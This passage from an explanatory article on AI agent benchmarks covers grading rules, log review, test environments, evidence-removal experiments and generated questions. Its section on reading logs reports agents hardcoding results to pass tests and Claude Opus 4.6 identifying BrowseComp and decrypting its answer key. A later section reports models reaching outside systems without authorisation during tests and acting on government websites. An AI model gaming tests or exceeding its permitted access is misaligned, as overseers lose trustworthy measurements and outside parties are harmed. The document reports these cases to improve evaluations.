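Questions with short answers are easier to grade than software, but the grading rule still affects the score. Exact matching, which GAIA uses, takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a question about what the Australian dollar is called has the gold answer "AUD", so a system that answers "Australian dollar" fails. "Germany" and "Federal Republic of Germany" don't match either.

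Clear instructions solve part of this problem. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that unstated assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. But an instruction to give only a number or name doesn't help when a country has two correct names.

Numerical answers need a tolerance because good sources disagree slightly. DRBENCHER's 2% margin would be too wide for years. If the correct answer were 1968, any year from 1929 to 2007 would be accepted. Years and small counts should match exactly, while the tolerance for a measured quantity should reflect how much reliable sources differ. It should also allow for errors that combine. If an agent's population figure is 1.5% too high and its land area figure is 1.5% too low, its population density will be about 3% too high.

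A language model acting as judge can match two names for the same country, but it can also accept wrong answers. One question in WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The gold answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge accepted it. The judge also passed empty replies to questions whose correct answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults in WebArena's graders raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2%. They recommend running a pilot before relying on a judge, to test its accuracy, consistency and resistance to answers written to manipulate it.

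Some questions have a list as their answer, and an agent can get part of a list right. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, present 900 research questions, many of them of this kind, such as which countries meet several conditions on population and health. If S is the set of answers an agent gives and G is the gold set, the scoring uses

precision P = |S ∩ G| / |S|, recall R = |S ∩ G| / |G| and F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

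Precision is the share of the agent's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the gold answers that it found. If a question asks for the planets of the solar system, an agent that lists all eight plus Pluto has a precision of 8/9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.94. An agent that lists only seven planets has a precision of 1, a recall of 7/8 and an F1 of 0.93. Wrong guesses lower precision, so an agent can no longer pad its list without risking a lower score.

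Gupta and colleagues also sort responses into four categories: fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct, and correct but with extra answers. If a question has a single answer, a response that offers two counts as a failure. Without that rule, a model asked for the capital of Australia would earn an F1 of 0.67 for answering "Canberra or Sydney".

The choice between F1 and the stricter measure can change a ranking, as the top four systems in their results show (all date from 2025):

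| System | Fully correct | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 14.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 19.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 12.8% | 76.9% |

GPT-5 ranks third by fully correct answers, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranks third by F1. Their difference in fully correct answers is within the margin of error, but GPT-5 was clearly more likely to find nothing. Someone who will check and extend the list may prefer the system with the higher F1, while fully correct answers are the more relevant measure for someone who needs a finished list.

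A complete answer key is especially important when answers are graded as sets. If five countries meet the conditions but the key contains only four, an agent that finds all five gets a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, because the fifth country is counted as wrong. DeepSearchQA guarded against this by having three reviewers research each question without seeing the gold answer. A language model decides which answers match, so judging errors are still possible.

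### Reading agents' logs

Grading only the result doesn't show whether an agent solved the task or found a way around it. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and kept the full logs. They used a language model to search the logs from four of the benchmarks for shortcuts, ignored instructions and technical problems.

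On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the search turned up eight cases in which an agent had found the gold answer online, either in a published copy of the dataset or in a research paper. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Correcting an answer key or a grading rule wouldn't necessarily reveal either problem, since the final answers may already meet the grading criteria.

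The logs also revealed a mistake in an official *scaffold*, the software that supplies an agent's model with prompts and tools and controls its steps. The scaffold, distributed with τ-bench, included worked examples for the agent to imitate, and some of these were tasks from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered the leak only after paying for the runs, and excluded those results.

In about 40% of failed runs on three benchmarks, the agent encountered at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. Agents can recover from such obstacles and then fail for other reasons, so the share of failures they caused may be lower. On AssistantBench, agents received conflicting instructions for when they found no answer. The benchmark's instructions called for a blank response, but the scaffold's called for an answer and a separate note of failure,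 so some agents lost marks for explaining why they had no answer.

A score of zero can also hide differences that would matter a great deal to a customer. An agent that declines to answer gets the same mark as one that books a flight with the wrong credit card.

Searching logs with a language model introduces its own errors. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which shows how often a flag is correct but gives little idea of how many cases the model missed.

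Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved search of the logs found three unintended solutions that the original search had missed. The improved search also flagged 11 in a multi-agent set-up. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those 11 questions, and the model still answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a change too small to notice on the leaderboard.

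Most of the 11 cases were ordinary leaks through papers and blog posts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 account, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*. In two runs, however, the model suspected that its question came from a test, identified the test and obtained the answer key. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that the model first ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of that benchmark's questions. BrowseComp's makers had encrypted the answers, but the method and the password were in their public code. That kind of encryption can keep answers out of training data, but it is weak protection against an agent that can search the web and write programs.

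### Frozen and live environments

BrowseComp's agents could find the key because they searched the live web. In a frozen environment, made of stored pages or copies of websites, developers can remove leaked answers, every agent sees the same material, and a site's new layout can't break the grader as it did in OSWorld.

Frozen test environments still have problems. One of WebArena's copied sites limits how quickly agents can send requests, which stopped some agents from completing tasks. SWE-bench Verified uses frozen versions of software, but models had learned many of the fixes in training. A frozen environment also can't test whether an agent can find this morning's news or handle a site that has just changed.

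DeepSearchQA compromises by having agents search the live web but asking about dated sources, such as a particular year's census, so the correct answers should stay the same. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a source can still disappear or change, and that someone has to review the questions periodically.

Agents can alter the live web by searching it. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* describes shopping sites that turn search queries into permanent pages, even when no product matches. An agent that types part of a test question into such a site may leave a page for later agents to find, so the web that agents search can change between runs of the same test.

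Live access can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation records and later described new safeguards in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These include a program that blocks an agent's action and alerts a person when the agent tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access.

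In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. While the suspension lasts, its internal tests of web research have to use stored or simulated pages, so the results will be weaker evidence of how an agent behaves on sites that change, fail or try to block it.

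## Experiments that remove evidence from multi-hop questions

A question can have a correct answer, a reliable grader and a working test environment and still not test what its designer intended. A "multi-hop" tick shows the designer meant solvers to work through several steps, but a solver who remembers Jørn Utzon's year of birth can answer the Sydney Opera House question without looking anything up. To find out whether solvers need those steps, researchers remove some of the evidence and check whether solvers can still answer.

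### HotpotQA

The tables in DRBENCHER and FRAMES both mark HotpotQA as multi-hop. To collect its roughly 113,000 questions, Yang, Qi and colleagues (*HOTPOTQA*, 2018) showed paid online workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and asked for a question that needed both. Most are *bridge questions*, in which one article leads to the other. For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader first has to learn that he is Thom Yorke. The other questions compare two things, such as two basketball players' careers. In the standard test, a system receives the two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight others that a search program chose for their similarity to the question.

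Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions by hand and judged that 92 needed multi-hop reasoning. A year later, in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) classified 100 bridge questions and judged that 27 needed it.

One example asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to use the reserve to identify the bonobo, then find its old name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can ignore the reserve. Of the 100 questions, 35 had a similar weakness. In 26 more, part of the question was redundant. One describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so the description isn't needed to identify him. Eight were ordinary one-step questions, and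 four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

The two counts differ mainly because Yang and colleagues looked at which facts the intended reasoning uses, while Min and colleagues looked at whether a reader with those ten paragraphs could answer without some of those facts.

Min and colleagues also built a model that reads each paragraph separately, so it cannot combine information from two. Its F1, which here measures word overlap with the gold answer, was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system at the time. The model still scored 52.1 when it saw only five words of each question, starting from the question word. People could also answer without combining paragraphs. Graduate students scored 87.4 on bridge questions with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when one of the two relevant paragraphs was missing.

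Much of the problem came from the supplied paragraphs. When the single-paragraph model had to search all of Wikipedia, its score fell to 38.4, about 10 points behind the best system. Min and colleagues then chose eight wrong paragraphs that were likely to fool the model, which reduced its score to 46.8. Retraining the model on similar paragraphs raised its score to 60.1.

### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

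*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) builds multi-hop questions from single-hop ones. It pairs questions when the answer to the first appears in the second. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so that question can be joined to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Before accepting a pair, they hide the linking name and have a trained model attempt "Who succeeded ___?" given the relevant paragraph and nine others. If the model finds the answer, the first hop is unnecessary and they discard the pair. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this test. They also require a first question that a model can't answer without any text.

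A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r. Following all k steps succeeds with probability pᵏ, so skipping ahead pays whenever

r > pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and three hops, pᵏ is about 0.73, so a model that can guess the last step 80% of the time (r = 0.8) does better by ignoring the first two. Longer chains increase this advantage because pᵏ shrinks while r stays the same, and the filter reduces it by lowering r.

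A model limited to one paragraph scored 64.8 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA (also questions about Wikipedia articles) and 32.0 on MuSiQue. It scored 59.2 on a version of MuSiQue built without the filter. This is good evidence that the filter works, although a program wrote the final wording of the questions in the unfiltered version, while people wrote it for MuSiQue.

### Removing one hop at a time

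The models in MuSiQue's filter date from around 2020, and current models have memorized far more. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested three recent models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. Each model was given a question with all its passages, then asked it again once for each hop, with the evidence for that hop deleted.

Their measure is the *Behavioral Necessity Rate*, or BNR. Among the items a model answers correctly with all the evidence, it is the average share of hops whose removal makes the model fail:

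BNR = (1/n) Σ fᵢ/hᵢ

Here n is the number of items answered correctly at first, hᵢ is the number of hops in item i, and fᵢ is the number of those hops whose removal causes a failure. Suppose a model attempts three items:

| Item | Hops | With all evidence | Removals that cause failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Opera House's architect turn 50? | 2 | Correct | 1 (his year of birth) | 1/2 |
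| What currency is used where Billy Giles died? | 3 | Correct | 1 (where he died) | 1/3 |
| A question the model can't answer | 2 | Wrong | – | – |

The model can name the designer of the Opera House from memory, without that passage. It can also identify Belfast, where Giles died, as a city in Northern Ireland and the pound as the currency there. The third item is left out of the average, so the BNR is (1/2 + 1/3)/2, or about 42%.

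A model might also fail because the deletion made the text shorter or harder to follow. As a control, Tao and colleagues deleted a similar amount of irrelevant text. These are the averages for the three models:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all evidence | Accuracy, control deletion | Accuracy, one hop removed | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 17.0% |
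| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% | 27.4% |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% | 43.5% |
| Plausible Distractors | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% | 48.9% |

The last two sets add false chains of reasoning to older questions. The control deletion made little difference on most benchmarks, so the losses come from removing the relevant evidence. But in every set, the answer was still correct after more than half of the deletions.

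Shortcuts like the one in the bonobo question can't fully explain MuSiQue's rate. A solver that reads only the last paragraph in the chain fails when that paragraph is removed, so its BNR is 1/2 on two-hop questions, 1/3 on three-hop questions and 1/4 on four-hop questions. Tao and colleagues used 430 questions with two hops, 244 with three and 116 with four, which would give this solver a BNR of about 41%. The models' BNR was well below that, at 27.4%, so they must often have given the right answer after the paragraph containing it had been removed, by recalling it, guessing it or finding it in another passage. Recall is the most likely explanation, since these are facts from Wikipedia.

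HotpotQA's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean its questions are worse. For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the deletion removed only the marked sentences from one article, leaving other sentences about the same subject, whereas for MuSiQue it removed the whole paragraph.

### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions so that models would need every hop. They replaced the names in each chain with invented ones, which stops a model from recalling the answer. They also split some facts into two statements that a model has to combine. For example, one sentence might give a manuscript's catalogue number, and another might say which museum displays the item with that number.

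The other main change was to add *competing paths*. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at Harbor Museum. If the text named no other museum, a solver asked where the son's manuscript is could just look for a museum. So the text also mentions that Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is at West Museum, and the solver has to distinguish the son from the nephew. Every hop has at least one competing path that leads all the way to a wrong answer.

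The average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. A solver that reads only the last paragraph would still have a BNR of about 41%, so the rebuilt questions make it much harder to skip the earlier hops. Deleting irrelevant text left about 90% of correct answers intact, while deleting a hop left only about 6%.

A smaller experiment separates the effects of the changes. On 73 questions, the average BNR was 23.3% for the originals and 57.9% after the new names and split facts. Adding either of two types of competing path raised it to about 86%, and adding both raised it to 91.3%. Invented names block most recall, but models could still skip many of the earlier hops until the text contained plausible alternatives. (The sample originally had 80 questions, but 7 turned out to be faulty. One asks, "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?" All nine models tested answered "Mahmoud Mirza", which is true,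 but the answer key has his brother.)

The rebuilt questions also separate the models more. Accuracy ranged from 86.1% to 88.7% on the original questions, a spread of 2.6 points, and from 68.5% to 83.5% on the rebuilt ones, a spread of 15.0 points. The wider spread may partly reflect differences in reasoning that the old questions hid because they didn't require every hop. But the new questions are also harder, and harder questions often spread models out when most scores are high. Between 64% and 70% of the wrong answers were those at the end of a competing path. Much of the new spread therefore reflects how carefully a model distinguishes a son from a nephew, and a benchmark with fewer near misses might rank the models differently.

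*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) also rebuilt MuSiQue questions with invented facts and false paths. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match score fell from 59.1% to 50.9% with invented facts, then to 47.7% with false paths added. The false paths caused about 28% of the total loss, whereas competing paths caused 85.5% of the loss in accuracy for six older models in Tao and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that *CRiT-QA* kept the real names in the question and changed the facts about them, so a model that answers from memory gives the true answer and is marked wrong. Its false paths also use clearly different relationships, which should make them easier to rule out than near misses.

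Tao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 81 FRAMES questions. The BNR was 7% to 8% for the originals and 89% to 90% after rebuilding. The sample was unusual, because all the questions have names as answers and the models got at least 97.5% of the originals right. FRAMES doesn't mark its hops, so a model had to propose each chain and quote a supporting passage for each step. Deleting the quoted passage leaves the rest of the article, which may contain the same fact in other words. The low BNR for the originals therefore shows that models could usually answer without one quoted passage, but not that they could answer without one of the several articles each question is supposed to need.

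A third set has 216 questions placed in documents of up to 575,000 tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word). The multiple-choice scores of 16 models span 59.2 points on this set, compared with 13.9 on LongBench v2, the benchmark it is modelled on. But the new questions are about invented facts and match LongBench v2's only in style, so this compares two different tests.

### Questions that don't give away the route

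A question can require every hop and still reveal which hops to take. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of asking a question whose answer is the former footballer Graham Cornes.

The first spells out the path: "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" An agent only has to carry out the steps in order.

The second describes the answer so precisely that only one person fits. The answer must be a former footballer who presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007. The agent can search for people who match some of the clues and check them against the rest. BrowseComp's questions are this type, and DRBENCHER's clues work similarly.

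The third gives neither kind of help: "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" This is normally a one-step question, but Song and colleagues make it multi-hop by changing the environment. Their benchmark, WebDetective, uses a copy of Wikipedia that hides each name in a chain until the agent has opened the page before it. Kane's page no longer reveals his father, so the agent has to go from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, then to her husband, and infer that he is probably Kane's father too.

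WebDetective selects its questions by removing evidence. A question qualified only if the language model Qwen3-235B failed it from memory, answered it with the full evidence, and failed it again when any one piece was missing. Human reviewers then accepted 200 of about 450 candidates, according to *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025), an earlier version of the WebDetective paper with longer appendices. Passing this filter shows that Qwen3-235B needed every hop, but a model that knows more might not need them all.

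Song and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2025. The best, o3-Pro, answered 56.0% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 and Grok-4 both answered 50.5%. With only 200 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points on each score, so these three are hard to rank.

A second measure, the share of questions for which a model had enough knowledge to answer, is more useful. Song and colleagues check which pages the model visited, then ask it directly about each missing fact, such as who Kane Cornes's brother is, and count facts it recalls the same as facts it found. A model is also counted as having enough knowledge if a judge can answer the question from the pages it visited. Qwen3-235B and o3-Mini both scored 21.5%, but Qwen3-235B had enough knowledge for 72.5% of the questions and o3-Mini for only 48.5%, so better search would probably help o3-Mini more.

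Song and colleagues may overstate their case when they conclude that combining evidence is the main bottleneck. Asking a model for the name of Kane's brother reveals that the brother matters, which a question without hints is supposed to test whether the model can work out. A model could know every fact in the chain and still fail because it never thought of the right route. The knowledge check can also be too strict. GPT-OSS-120B answered 24% of the questions correctly but supposedly had enough knowledge for only 16%, so some of its correct answers must have come from recall or guesswork that the check missed.

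The paper also lacks the most direct test of whether hints matter: asking the same 200 questions in the same altered Wikipedia with the path spelled out. Without that test, the low scores could be due as much to the hidden links, or to the limits on tool calls and text length, as to the missing hints.

### Failing to find evidence and failing to use it

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation for scientific papers. Each of its 1,011 multiple-choice questions starts an agent at one paper, from which it follows citations to the one or two papers that contain the answer. The agent has a limited budget for searching and reading. *Paper recall* is the share of questions for which the agent opens at least one section of every required paper, and *conversion* is the share of those questions that it answers correctly.

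These are results for six of the 19 models. The first two columns cover the 443 questions that need two papers, and the last covers all questions:

| Model | Paper recall | Conversion | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 97.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.1% | 86.1% | 64.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 50.4% | 44.1% |
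| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.3% | 46.5% | 41.3% |

Gemma and Kimi find both papers about equally often, but Gemma is far better at using them. A developer would want to improve Gemma's search and Kimi's reasoning, but could not tell that from accuracy alone.

Conversion rates still reflect some search failures, because an agent can open the right paper and read the wrong section. MiniMax opened both papers for 55.3% of these questions but reached a relevant section in both for only 33.4%. So in about 40% of the cases counted as successful retrieval, it hadn't seen all the evidence. The rates also cover different questions for each model, because each finds different papers. Park and colleagues therefore compare models in pairs, using only questions where both found the papers, and many of the middle-ranking models are too close to separate.

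We can also estimate from the published figures how often models answer correctly without opening every required paper. On questions where they left at least one required paper unopened, Gemini 3 Pro was correct about 57% of the time and GPT-5.3 Codex about 63%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Many questions therefore didn't require reading all the papers they were designed around, perhaps because the models remembered the papers, ruled out weak options or found enough in the abstracts, which they can read without opening a section.

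### When a low rate is a fault

A Behavioral Necessity Rate depends on the model and the test set-up as well as the benchmark. A newer model that remembers more facts will tend to have a lower rate on the same questions. The prompt can also raise the rate. Tao and colleagues' prompt for the MuSiQue questions tells models to answer from the given passages, so a model that obeys strictly may decline to answer when a passage is missing, even if it knows the fact, and this counts as a failure.

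The rate also can't show what a model did when it had all the evidence, and Tao and colleagues make the same point about their measure. A low rate shows that the model could manage without a passage, but it may have used the passage when it was there.

In ordinary work, it is often best to recall a fact from memory. A research assistant who knows who designed the Sydney Opera House should not spend ten minutes looking it up, unless the job requires a source. If a score is meant to measure how often a system answers questions like these correctly, a low rate is not a flaw.

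It becomes a fault when people use the score to predict performance on material that the model can't have learned, such as a company's internal documents or this week's news. Recall then inflates the score, more for some models than others, as the BrowseComp scores without tools suggest. A low rate is also a fault if the benchmark claims to measure reading or the combining of evidence, since a correct answer is weak evidence of either.

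If two passages contain the same fact, deleting one should make no difference, so it is a mistake to label either as essential. Tao and colleagues found signs of this in LongBench v2 when they removed a random fifth of each document three separate times. If each answer depended on a single place in the text, about 51% (0.8³) of the initially correct answers should have stayed correct all three times. Between 75% and 82% did, although recall and lucky guesses among the four options could account for part of the difference.

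A high rate isn't enough to make a good benchmark either. Questions about chains of invented manuscripts and museums can require every hop and still poorly represent the research people want agents to do. Rebuilding a benchmark this way makes its scores better evidence of careful reading, but may make its questions less realistic.

### Agents on the open web

These deletion experiments all depend on controlling what the model can read. A fact on the live web may appear on hundreds of pages, so experimenters can't delete it. One of those pages may already combine the facts that a question's designer meant the agent to find separately, so a hop count such as the one in DRBENCHER's complexity index poorly predicts how many pages an agent will need to open.

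The ability to work around a missing source is also a strength in an agent. If a company's website is offline and the agent finds the same figure in a regulator's database, it has done its job well, but a deletion test would record the website as unnecessary. When a test finds few sources necessary, the result should be interpreted differently depending on whether the agent found other sources or answered from memory.

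Developers can separate the two by running the same questions without tools, with a frozen collection of pages, and with the key pages removed from that collection. The first run shows how much the model already knows. If the model succeeds in the third run but not in the first, developers should be able to see in the logs where it found the missing fact. For a test on the live web, developers can still do the run without tools and read the logs, and they can choose facts too recent for the model to have learned, as *LiveBrowseComp* does. Using recent facts rules out most recall, but an agent may still find a single page with the whole answer.

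## Comparisons of generated and human-written questions

A developer who wants questions about recent facts, or questions with a fixed number of hops, can pay people to write them or generate them with a program or language model. Generation is cheaper, so the developer can replace questions once models have learned them. It also gives the developer direct control over the questions' structure. The concern is that generated questions may be unnatural, follow narrow templates or be biased towards the model that wrote them.

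Generating questions can be much cheaper than paying people to write them. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, generated 278 customer-service tasks for $725, or about $2.60 each. Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, in *MONACO*, paid crowd workers to write and answer 1,315 research questions that each break down into many smaller ones. At their published rates, paying for one answer to each smaller question would cost about $21,000, or $16 per research question. The tasks are very different, however, and the $2.60 appears to cover only the cost of running models.

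### The same agents on both kinds of item

Early evidence suggested that generated items were too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović had language models write new versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. The new items often met the original annotation guidelines, but they were easier for models than the human-written ones.

Newer generators are designed to produce difficult questions directly. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from human-curated benchmarks in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. A model plans a task, builds the data files and works out the answer, then attempts the task several times. If it succeeds too often, or the answer is unclear, it revises the task, for up to ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a set of tasks this way.

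Ten agents averaged 79.8% on the human-curated biology tasks, 57.4% on Opus's and 74.1% on Sol's. In materials science, their scores on the human-curated set all lay between 92.7% and 97.7%, while on Opus's tasks they ranged from 21.3% to 90.0%. The generated tasks therefore separate these agents far better. (The materials benchmark is not a pure case of human writing, since its makers derived its tasks from a software package's code and documentation.)

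Faulty tasks would also lower scores. Kim and colleagues had Opus 4.8 and Sol rate the quality of all the tasks, which is weak evidence because the two models were judging their own work. Even so, the models rated the generated materials tasks lower on whether they had a clear, checkable answer (3.5 and 3.9 out of 5, against 4.8 for the human-curated ones). The generated tasks still scored higher overall because the models rated them as more useful and better suited to agents.

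GPT-6 Astra is a better check because it generated none of the tasks. It scored 96% on Sol's biology tasks, so few of them can be faulty unless Astra shares the answer key's errors. It scored 81% on Opus's biology tasks, so many more of those could be faulty.

The generated biology tasks rank the agents in roughly the same order as the human-curated ones. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.76 for both generators, where 1 means an identical order. Astra and Claude Opus 5 take the first two places on all three sets. The comparison is rough because the scores on the human-curated set come from a public leaderboard and some agents ran with different settings.

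Keren and colleagues compared generated tasks for customer-service agents with human-written ones from a corrected version of τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. Task writers normally imagine a customer's problem and then work out which tools solve it. Keren and colleagues reversed the order. A simple statistical model proposes sequences of tool calls, a language model judges whether each is plausible, and a clustering step picks sequences that differ from one another. Gemini models then write a customer and a database to fit each sequence. Finally, they make the customer vaguer or less cooperative and add decoys, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats.

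These are the success rates with Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer:

| Agent | Airline, human | Airline, generated | Retail, human | Retail, generated | Telecom, human | Telecom, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 64% | 67% | 54% | 81% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 34% | 88% | 44% | 90% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 21% | 79% | 36% | 35% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 49% | 92% | 59% | 55% | 44% |
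| Qwen-32B | 50% | 13% | 48% | 27% | 40% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% | 41% | 47% | 47% | 53% | 48% |

The models rank in nearly the same order on the human-written and generated telecom tasks. On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash tie for first on the human-written set, but Claude leads by 30 points on the generated set.

The ranking also depends on which model plays the customer. For the five agents that ran with both Gemini and GPT-5.2 in that role, the rank correlation between the human-written and generated airline tasks is −0.1 with Gemini and 0.82 with GPT-5.2. Both figures are imprecise because each set has only 50 airline tasks and some scores are a point apart. Still, the difference suggests that a changed ranking may not be due to the questions alone.

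In the airline and retail tasks, adding awkward customers and decoys cut two agents' success rates by 36% to 55% relative to the plain generated versions. A human author could add both to a human-written task, so the drop does not show that generation itself makes tasks hard.

The results count against the worry about narrow templates. On some measures, the generated tasks have more than twice the variety of tool combinations found in the human-written ones, because the method picks sequences that differ in structure, while authors who start from a customer's problem never survey the possible sequences. There is also some evidence that the generated tasks can be solved. Keren and colleagues kept a task only if an agent could complete it with partial hints. On human-written tasks with known faults, this check caught all 8 faulty airline tasks and, judging from the reported rates, about 7 of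 the 9 faulty retail ones. It also rejected around a fifth of the sound tasks.

### How much depends on the model that writes the questions

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested models on their ability to write benchmarks. They condensed four existing benchmarks, on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, into outlines of topics and terms. Six "designer" models then wrote questions from the outlines, with quotas for topic, format and difficulty, and ten models answered them. The results form a matrix in which each cell is one model's score on one designer's questions.

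The designers wrote 16,669 questions. Automatic checks, some by a model judge, removed about 11%. For the rest, Zheng and colleagues calculated *discrimination*, the correlation between answering a question correctly and doing well on the other questions. It is high when strong models pass and weak ones fail. A negative value means weaker models do better on the question, often because the gold answer is wrong.

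| Designer | Average discrimination | Questions removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.301 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.205 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.213 | 7.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.241 | 10.9% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 0.209 | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.189 | 14.1% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers that write more invalid questions also write less discriminating ones, with a correlation of −0.62. The correlation is based on six designers and shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini. The idea is plausible, since a wrong answer key penalises strong models, but the correlation is weak evidence for it.

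There is stronger evidence that designers differ and that their order changes with the subject. Qwen3-Next comes last overall but wrote the most discriminating computer-science questions in Chinese, at 0.434. The checks removed 6.4% of Llama 4 Maverick's computer-science questions in English and 23.9% of those in Chinese. Skill at answering questions also only weakly predicts skill at writing them (rank correlation of about 0.37).

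The automatic checks may remove questions that a person would find no fault with. Two people reviewed 146 questions, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%). They found none in the 22 from Doubao, although the automatic checks had removed an eighth of its questions. The review covered too few questions per designer to show whether the checks are too strict.

Zheng and colleagues also ranked the answerers on each designer's questions and compared these rankings with a reference ranking. Agreement varied sharply between subjects. Some reference rankings came from the generated questions themselves, so good agreement would not always mean agreement with a human-written test.

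### Whether generators favour themselves

On English computer-science questions, which Claude and Grok models also helped write and answer, most model families did slightly better on their own questions. GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on questions written by a GPT model than on the others, and Gemini models scored 1.8 points higher on their own. Qwen models scored 3.1 points lower on their own questions, and Claude models 9.1 points lower.

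A family that writes easy questions will appear to favour itself. A rough correction is to compare each family's gap with how hard its questions were for all the answerers. For seven of the eight families, this leaves a gap of only about a point in either direction. The exception is Claude, whose questions were about 3 points harder than other designers' for the answerers as a whole but 9 points harder for Claude itself. So there is little sign here of generators favouring their own family, at least on short exam questions.

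A method that keeps the tasks its own generator fails can create the opposite bias. In Kim and colleagues' study, the ten agents averaged 66.2% on Opus 4.8's tasks and 75.4% on Sol's, a gap of about 9 points. Opus 4.8 scored 20 points lower on its own tasks than on Sol's, while Sol scored only 1 point higher on its own tasks than on Opus's. Each generator therefore did roughly 8 to 11 points worse on its own tasks than their general difficulty would suggest.

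Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 19.5 points on the tasks that Opus 4.8 had generated, but by only 6.6 points on Sol's tasks. GPT-6 Astra beat Sol by 15.1 points on Sol's tasks, but by only 3.3 points on Opus 4.8's. Kim and colleagues take the larger leads as a sign of how quickly newer agents overtake a fixed benchmark, but most of the apparent progress probably comes from selecting tasks that the older model failed. DRBENCHER's difficulty filter could penalise gpt-oss-120b in the same way.

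### Fresh items and invented worlds

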